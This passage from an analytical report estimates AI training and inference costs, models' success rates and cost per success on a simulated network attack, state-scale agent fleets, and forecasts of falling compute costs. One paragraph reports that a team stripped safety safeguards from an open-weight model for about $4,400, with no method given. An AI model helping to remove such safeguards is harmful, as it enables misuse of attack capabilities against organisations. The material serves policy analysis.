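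Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* kept the growth figure of 2.4 times a year in 2025 and put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gives a rough check. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives about $310 million for the most expensive run of that month. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's training at around $500 million. The run took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which at a third of peak speed is some 420 million H100-hours, or 200,000 chips for three months. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $840 million. A change of accounting method can produce a gap as large as the one between these two estimates, and as large as the gap from the trend.

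A year later, Epoch AI still listed no larger run, but developers had kept spending. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI attributes the reversal to new methods of training models to reason. As an illustration, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use these methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

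By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months, a rate at which the saving could not last long. A post-training cost of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the old pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected the next major model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also thought that GPT-5 had taken more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

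Company budgets are thus a better measure of recent growth than individual runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has roughly quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's has roughly tripled. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include inference for customers, so they do not measure the cost of developing a model.

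Research compute is also getting harder to separate from compute spent on using models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This use is technically inference, but its purpose is to develop the next model, so an estimate of R&D compute should include it.

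Building a data centre costs more than using it for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. One such site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At a third of its peak speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run, which was among the largest of 2025, in 25 days. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned deployments costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the profits of the leading developers.

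### How well compute predicts capability

All this would be of limited use if compute told us little about what a model can do. The largest test so far comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

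ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + model

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of a correct answer. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's advantage over others with the same compute, its "secret sauce", and the model term captures whatever remains. Using ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

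Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts it to an equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, so its models performed as if they had used 60 times as much compute as those of a typical small developer. For DeepSeek, the multiple was only 2.3. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After the adjustment for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

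Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers explain 14%, and factors specific to individual models explain nearly half. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

The frontier figure needs careful reading because it comes from splitting up the scores of the top models, chiefly Llama 2 70B at the start of the period and GPT-4.5 at the end. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues took the inputs from LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, as they did for other large closed models. Their total for GPT-4.5 is about 4×10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the largest run known to Epoch AI, which expects GPT-4.5 to have used slightly less compute than Grok 4.

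The conclusion still holds, though less strongly, when GPT-4.5's compute estimate is corrected. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. In the published calculation, growth in compute contributes 2.9, more than the whole increase, and GPT-4.5's unusually poor efficiency offsets part of that. If GPT-4.5 instead used 5×10^26 FLOP and the slope stays the same, compute contributes 2.2 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and scaling remained the largest source of progress at the frontier.

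Compute explains so much at the frontier and so little elsewhere mostly because differences in compute are much larger there. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands in two years, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency. When two models of the same year differ in compute by a factor of three, efficiency decides which is better. Josephson notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better-connected chips. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed the other open models of its time. Transformer describes Grok 4 as not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run. An analyst can safely say that a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute will not match its best model of the same year, but compute alone is weak evidence about whether a developer with a third of it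 will.

The 809 models are also unsuitable for some purposes. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten, frontier progress looked less dependent on scale, though scale was still the main driver. The study also measured performance on a knowledge test, which is a very different task from a 20-hour network attack.

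### Time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, deal with a measure closer to such an attack, METR's time horizon. Their argument has three steps. First, the horizon depends on effective compute, that is, training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Second, better algorithms come from experiments, which themselves take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time. Third, developers divide their compute between experiments and training in fairly constant proportions. If both the horizon and R&D compute have grown at steady rates, it follows that

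growth of horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the effect of more training compute with the algorithms held fixed, and k is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for k at OpenAI. With the same algorithms, a developer would need 4.6 times the training compute to double the horizon, for example from 10 hours to 20, which is how long a human expert takes to complete The Last Ones. Ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, and the experiments have time to improve the algorithms, the horizon grows nearly eightfold.

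They tested the first step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their methods and differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. This fit is encouraging, but it is based on 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The curve also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

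If the equation holds, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues combined the equation with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They found that models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The main objection is to the second step. If skilled labour limits the development of new algorithms and AI systems can supply that labour, progress could speed up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this possibility. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers would have a larger effect if their numbers grew much faster than those of human staff.

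Events since 2024 also fit the equation badly. It assumes that the horizon doubles steadily every seven months. AISI estimates that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is growth of about sevenfold a year. To match that, the equation would require R&D compute to grow about ninefold a year. OpenAI's R&D compute spending less than doubled in 2025, and cheaper chips cannot make up the difference. The most likely explanation is the one Epoch AI gives for GPT-5, which is that modest spending on post-training brought unusually large gains for a period. The equation may describe the long run well and still be wrong by years about any particular milestone. It is most useful as a reminder that a slowdown in compute growth would probably also slow algorithmic progress.

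### Putting bounds on closed models

No public estimate exists of the compute that went into the closed models of 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The running example therefore lacks an estimate, because the first model to complete The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts was the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. An analyst can still set limits on how much compute these models took.

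The number of chips available and the length of the training run limit how much compute Anthropic could have used. Epoch AI converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and judges that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Using all 1.7 million H100-equivalents for nine months at a third of peak speed would take 1.3×10^28 FLOP. Anthropic's run must have been far smaller, since the company also had customers to serve and experiments to run. Using a quarter of those chips for three months at the same speed would take 1.1×10^27 FLOP. For comparison, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in late 2025 that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

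An estimate based on spending is more realistic. If Anthropic's compute spending grew 4 times a year from $433 million in 2023, it would have reached about $7 billion in 2025. If half of that went to R&D, and final runs took 10% to 23% of that half, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic would have spent roughly $330 million to $780 million on final runs. With chips costing $2 an hour and running at a third of peak speed, that would pay for 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 FLOP across all the models it released that year. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, when budgets were larger, and Anthropic may have devoted an unusually large share to it.

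Benchmark scores provide a cross-check on compute estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its scores, using models whose compute is known. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread between efficient and inefficient models, so such an estimate must be rough, even before accounting for reasoning training. It can expose an error of a factor of a hundred but is too imprecise to distinguish 2×10^26 from 5×10^26.

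A reasonable range for the final training run of Mythos Preview is therefore 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, or about $170 million to $1.7 billion at the rental price. The upper end is more certain than the lower because chips and budgets limit the size of a run, whereas GPT-5 showed that a smaller run can produce a better model. If the run cost $500 million and Anthropic's research spending followed the usual pattern, the R&D compute behind it cost $2 billion to $5 billion, excluding salaries.

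That estimate is for the first developer to reach this capability, starting from scratch. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often as the first version AISI tested, though ten attempts with each are too few to establish that the improvement was real. Only Anthropic knows how much training separated the two versions, but if the improvement was real, the additional compute that took the model past the 50% threshold could have been a small fraction of the total.

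## Pricing a capability at the point of use

The final training run of Mythos Preview probably cost between $170 million and $1.7 billion, but Anthropic only had to pay that once. Anyone who uses the model to attack a network pays for inference on every attempt. The inference cost determines how often anyone can use the capability and, for the hardest tasks, who can use it at all.

### How extra compute buys capability

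An AI agent, a model that acts by issuing commands and reading the results, can use extra tokens in two ways. It can make one long attempt, which gives it time to explore, notice a mistake and try another route, or it can make several shorter attempts to get more chances to succeed.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. A party willing to pay 13 times as much per attempt could therefore reach a 50% threshold with a model that others rate at 30% based on tests with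 50 million tokens, without waiting for a better model.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in an economical setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize first estimated that the economical setting cost about $20 per task, which implies about $3,400 per task for the high-compute setting. It later raised its estimates about tenfold.

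More compute doesn't help on every task. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. This is probably because an agent can run its code or test its exploit, but has no similar way to check medical advice. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. Over the past year of releases, AISI's trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million, so a party that spends heavily sees faster progress than one that doesn't.

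### Cost per success

The basic calculation is

expected cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $100, a success costs $400 on average. Irregular proposed this measure for cyber tasks. Evaluators can compute it from test results by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

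The formula slightly overstates the cost when successful attempts stop early. With p as the success rate, a more exact version is

cost per success = cost of a successful attempt + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failed attempt

Budgeting for the average number of attempts is also risky. At a 30% success rate, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average, but nine to be 95% sure of at least one success. At 60%, four attempts are enough for the same certainty.

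The cost per success depends on the token budget. If the budget is too small, nearly every attempt fails and the cost per success is very high. A budget that is too large also raises the cost, because the user keeps paying for attempts that went wrong long before. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success is lowest between these extremes.

The dip is easy to misread if the success rates are averages over many tasks, because short attempts may be solving the same easy tasks repeatedly and never the hard ones. In AISI's example, a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens per attempt works out at 40 million tokens per success, while 30% at 50 million works out at 167 million, about four times as many. No model has completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a thousand attempts at 2 million each would probably all fail.

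### The price of a completed attack

AISI has published token budgets and success rates for The Last Ones, but no price for any model that finished it. One widely repeated figure is $12,500 per attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces it to an essay by Drew Breunig, who multiplied AISI's budget of 100 million tokens by Mythos Preview's list price of $125 per million output tokens.

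That is an upper limit, because output is a small part of what an agent uses. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole history of its work, and the provider keeps the processed history in memory (a cache) instead of processing it again. Cached tokens cost much less than newly processed ones. They make up more than 85% of all agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. One consultancy found that 96% of its agents' input was earlier conversation.

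Caching greatly reduces the bill. The list price of Opus 4.6 is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, yet AISI put a 100-million-token attempt at about $85, or 85 cents per million. A plausible mix of 96% cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, 3% new input and 1% output would cost $88.

Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview used the same mix of tokens, an attempt cost about $425. Crosley scales the cost the same way and gets "a few hundred dollars".

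| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt | Complete attacks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | none | unknown |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | none | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | none | unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | about $425 (scaled) | 3 of 10 | about $1,400 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | about $425 (scaled) | 6 of 10 | about $700 |

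Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The later checkpoint's results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the cost per success between about $480 and $1,600. The central estimate of $700 would fall to about $410 if successful attempts finished after only 30 million tokens. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough to rule out $12,500.

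DeepSeek V4-Pro is by far the cheapest model in the table, but it never finished this task, so its price doesn't show what completing the task would cost. On narrow cyber tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, at list prices. An analyst therefore has to establish that a model passes the threshold before comparing costs. Cheap models usually pass it later, and the price of the capability then drops suddenly.

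A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The later checkpoint did it for about $700, roughly a quarter of that. The difference can be much larger. Crosley cites an AISI test in which GPT-5.5 took ten minutes and $1.73 to solve a reverse-engineering problem that had taken an expert about 12 hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, which would be $90 for The Last Ones. The later checkpoint probably cost more than this because of Mythos Preview's high launch price more than because of the task, since Anthropic lists the later Mythos 5 at 40% of that price.

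None of these figures includes the people who choose the target, obtain the initial access and deal with what the agent brings back.

### When almost every attempt fails

Average cost per success is least informative when success is rare. Suppose a developer runs a model once on each of 100 unsolved mathematical problems, at $300 per attempt, and the model solves two. The total cost is $30,000, or $15,000 per solution.

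Spending on the mathematical problems differs from spending on the network attack. Each new attempt at The Last Ones has a real chance of completing the same task. In the mathematical case, the average may combine a few problems the model can solve with many it cannot solve at any budget. Someone who pays $15,000 can expect a solution to some problem in the set, but has no assurance of solving any particular one.

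The right measure also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that will take any victim can spread its attempts over thousands of companies and profit wherever the agent succeeds, so it should look at the average cost per success. An intelligence service that wants to break into one particular ministry needs to know the success rate against that ministry. If that rate is close to zero, a larger budget will improve its chances very little.

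### From one agent to a fleet

Almost any government can afford $700 for one completed attack, so the price of a single task is a poor guide to rivalry between states. The number of agents a state can run at the same time is a better guide, and it depends largely on memory.

An attempt with 100 million tokens needs surprisingly little arithmetic. If 96% of the tokens come from the cache, only 4 million need processing. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that takes about 8×10^17 FLOP, which one H100 at a third of its 16-bit peak would finish in 40 minutes. But the chips must hold the cached history of every running agent in fast memory and read from it constantly. As a first approximation,

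agents at once = (total memory − memory for the model's weights) ÷ memory per agent

Suppose a model's weights take up 600 gigabytes of memory and each agent's history takes up 10. A server with eight chips and 1,000 gigabytes of memory can hold 40 agents, or five per chip. A rack of 72 newer chips working as one machine, with 20,000 gigabytes, can hold 1,940, or 27 per chip. Each newer chip has a little over twice the memory but holds about five times as many agents, because more chips share one copy of the weights.

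For this reason, a count of operations per second understates how fast the supply of agents is growing. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Epoch AI models a workload in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of cached history and about 1,000 new ones. On that workload, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200. The Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB300, accounts for 73% of the world's inference capacity for agents but only half of its peak computing power.

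These are theoretical capacities. When Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3 running on real GB300s, the chips delivered about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the absolute level, as long as the error is similar for old and new chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller multiple than for the whole stock. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform should bring a gain of about 2.2 times instead of 8.

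Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. It bases this estimate on the expected supply of memory, measured serving speeds and the cost of an agent-hour. The real number will be lower, because developers also need those chips for training and ordinary chat.

A separate measurement makes the figure for open models plausible. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware test that replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent busy throughout. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results, which put the GB300 at about 61,000 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 30 gigawatts, the upper end of Epoch AI's forecast for American AI data centres in late 2027, would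 support about 1.8 billion agents.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company could deploy about 7 million, but a different method, which compares computing power with that of the human brain, gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI adds that current systems cannot do many of the tasks people do, whatever their inference budget. Estimates like these are much more useful for comparing one country's fleet of agents with another's than for deciding how many employees a fleet could replace.

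### What chips add to a stolen or open model

A state that steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model, gets the capability at once. Safeguards are a small obstacle. Crosley cites an Anthropic report in which a team with no experience of removing safeguards stripped them from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, using about $4,400 worth of chip time. The state's chips then limit what it can do with the model.

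Nvidia's results give 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. A state with 72 GB300s could run about 4,100 agents, while one with 72 H200s could run about 100. If an attempt at a network like The Last Ones takes ten hours and succeeds 10% of the time, as Kimi K3 did, then

successes per day = agents × (24 ÷ hours per attempt) × success rate

which gives about 1,000 a day for the first state and 24 for the second. The ten hours are an assumption, and Kimi K3 is so large that both fleets would probably be smaller. NVIDIA claims that GB300s deliver up to 15 times the throughput of H200s per megawatt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These are a vendor's best cases, but the direction makes sense, because a larger model leaves less memory for agents on a small machine.

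For espionage against a few poorly defended targets, 24 successes a day is already more than a state could follow up, so denying it newer chips would change little. But even if both sides have the same weights, a fleet forty times larger is a real advantage in a campaign against thousands of companies at once, or in automated AI research, where a developer might want as many agents as it can run.

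Defence also needs a lot of computing power, though perhaps less than one would expect. Breunig argues that a defender has to spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. But users of the same software can share the cost of checking it, while an attacker has to pay for each break-in. Crosley describes an exercise in which a frontier model found a five-step route into a copy of AISI's own research platform for under £150 in tokens. At that price, checking 100,000 organizations would cost under £15 million, which a middle power could easily afford. AISI's exercise was short of experienced engineers, who had to separate the serious findings from the noise.

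A government that plans to rent computing power in a crisis might also find that the price has risen or that the owners have kept the chips for themselves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that demand from agents may soon exceed supply, especially for work with long histories. Frontier access would then become more expensive, and users unwilling to pay more would move to smaller models.

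### Whether the cost burden lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that paying for capability at the time of use changes who gets it first. A developer can spread the cost of training over every user, so a $500 million training run comes to 50 cents per use over a billion uses. The cost of inference can't be spread this way, because each task needs its own computation. If the first system to match human experts costs thousands of dollars per task, its developer cannot run a million copies on the first day. Access then goes to those who can pay, and the shock to everyone else is smaller and slower. Stolen or published weights are also worth less, because whoever runs them must still pay for inference on each task.

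Ord also concluded that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute, because a model below the legal threshold may do dangerous things when a user spends enough on each task. He was less certain about inference that developers use during training, for instance to generate training examples for the next model. The developer pays for this inference only once, so the resulting model could again be cheap to run.

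Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that although users pay for inference each time they use a model, the burden doesn't last, because the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. It also argues that the data on reinforcement learning are too thin to show that further gains require longer and more expensive reasoning, and that developers have probably made this training much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

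Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give each side some support in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on using more expensive models. The newest capabilities can therefore stay expensive while older ones get cheaper.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that part of the disagreement comes from conflating two reasons for rising bills. A model may use more tokens on the same task, which cannot go on for long before people become cheaper. Or it may take on bigger tasks, which need more tokens just as they take a person more hours. AISI finds that agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Redwood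 Research believes that most recent progress is of the second, sustainable kind, and its estimate that the cost relative to human labour has not risen supports this. If it is right, the burden Ord describes is heavy only for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

In the running example, thousands of organizations could have paid roughly $1,400 per success for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026, but they couldn't use it because Anthropic restricted access. Ord's argument fits better where one project needs thousands of agents for weeks, as automated research might. At 85 cents per million tokens, 10,000 agents using a billion tokens each would cost $8.5 million. A well-funded developer can pay that today, while a university would have to wait for the price to fall, and even a one-year wait could be strategically important.

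Epoch AI's reply strengthens Ord's concern about legal thresholds. As tokens get cheaper, more users can afford budgets of 100 million tokens or more, including on models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. More users could then push a small model past a dangerous level of capability, and a rule that ignored small models would miss these cases. If inference stayed expensive, few people could afford to do this, and the rule would miss few cases.

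## Projecting how fast the cost falls

A final training run like the one behind Mythos Preview costs roughly $500 million in 2026. Few developers can pay that, but the same capability will take less compute next year, and each unit of compute will probably be cheaper. Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things. An analyst has to choose the rate that fits the question before forecasting.

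Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year. Algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods and data, gets more capability out of each operation. Later developers can also learn from existing models, so the compute they need falls even faster. The rate of that fall, called the catch-up rate, already includes algorithmic progress. A forecast should therefore multiply the chip rate by either the algorithmic rate or the catch-up rate, not both.

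### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, after inflation. This figure tracks the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. Comparing individual chips over a longer period gives the same rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, in 2025 dollars, but is roughly 200 times as fast. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which over nine years is also 1.49× a year.

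Performance per dollar improves in jumps, so the average rate is a poor forecast for any single year. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips grew to make up most new spending. For developers who rent chips, a shortage can also keep prices high even as the chips improve.

### Algorithmic progress

The most widely cited estimate, that pre-training methods became 3× as efficient each year, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models, relating each one's loss to its number of parameters, its training data and its date. The fit implies a total efficiency gain of about 20,000× over nine years.

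In 2025 Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss, and found 6× a year. They assumed that

capability score = k × log10(compute) + b

where k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls each year by a factor of 10^(yearly rise in b ÷ k). They estimated k from a few families of Meta's Llama models, and a modest error in k changes the answer a great deal. As an illustration, if b rises by 8 points a year, a k of 10 gives 6.3× a year and a k of 5 gives 40×. The range around their estimate is accordingly wide, from 2× to 50×.

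Ho himself doubts these numbers. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), he says one of his models wrongly assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date. Correcting this could reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the published figure.

Some methods also help more as compute grows, which makes past rates hard to interpret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5. Developers switched to the Transformer once, around 2018, but the benefit kept growing as they trained larger models.

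*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) shows how an advantage that grows with model size can look like continuing progress. Suppose the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 model sizes than at 2018 sizes. A researcher comparing the two years would find a gain of 1.39× a year even if nobody had improved a method in between.

The evidence for this effect comes from small experiments, none above 10^18 FLOP. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gives progress of 2.23× a year, mostly from the Transformer and from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Extending them by five orders of magnitude makes the result uncertain, but if it holds, the historical 3× overstates how much new methods alone will help a follower. Anthropic almost certainly already used a Transformer and the corrected division for Mythos Preview, and a follower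 trying to match it with less compute gains nothing from methods that help only at larger scale.

Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text, and spend billions of dollars on data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that learning methods themselves have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction. It describes itself as quick work by a non-expert, but Ho also thinks data may account for most of the gain.

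A small model called nanochat illustrates this split. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that it costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper chips, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from code better fitted to the hardware and 8× from better data. The total fall, including the effect of cheaper chips, averages 2.5× a year over seven years.

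### Catch-up progress

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses a simpler question, which is how much less compute later models need to reach a score that an earlier model has already reached. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, the paper selects the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fits a line through their compute and release dates.

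In the data from 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline across scores was 16× a year, and the mean, weighted by the analyst's confidence in each line, was about 60×. Overall, MIRI expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

A trend line fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. At one score the rate was 30,000× a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a 244-million-fold fall over twelve months. The difference between the two models mostly reflects how inefficiently xAI had used its compute. The median is less sensitive to such outliers than the mean, so the median of 16× is the better summary of MIRI's data.

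Even 16× is far above 3×, and the Transformer can't explain the gap, because nearly all the models of 2023 to 2025 already used it. Distillation explains some of the gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

Reasoning training also lowers the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Ho and a co-author estimate the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, but extra inference compute offsets part of that saving. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, yet it costs more to run because it generates many more tokens per answer.

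Finally, later developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can tune for them. The compute needed to reach a given benchmark score may therefore fall faster than the compute needed for a long task such as The Last Ones. Ho expects this to inflate the estimates only slightly, since models carry some of their skill over to new tasks, but nobody has measured the effect.

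### From a rate to a date

With a rate chosen, the time until a training run fits a given budget is

years = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly decline)

The yearly decline in cost is the fall in the compute needed multiplied by the gain in chip performance per dollar. If the compute needed falls 3× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year, the cost falls 4.5× a year. For a $5 million budget to cover what was a $500 million run, the cost has to fall 100-fold, which takes ln(100) / ln(4.5) = 4.61 / 1.50 = 3.1 years.

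| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with chips | Years from $500 million to $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | none | 1.5× | 11.5 |
| GPT-2 to nanochat | – | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 4.5× | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 8.9× | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 15× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 24× | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 89× | 1.0 |

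The chip rate matters little, since an older figure of 1.3× a year would lengthen the wait at 3× only from 3.1 years to 3.4. The tenfold uncertainty about the starting cost, that of the run behind Mythos Preview, has a larger effect. It moves the date by about nine months at 16× and by a year and a half at 3×.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check. By the amortized method, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3's cost $5.4 million 21 months later. The cost fell 3.1× a year, including gains from better chips. DeepSeek-V3 is the better model, so the cost of matching GPT-4 must have fallen faster.

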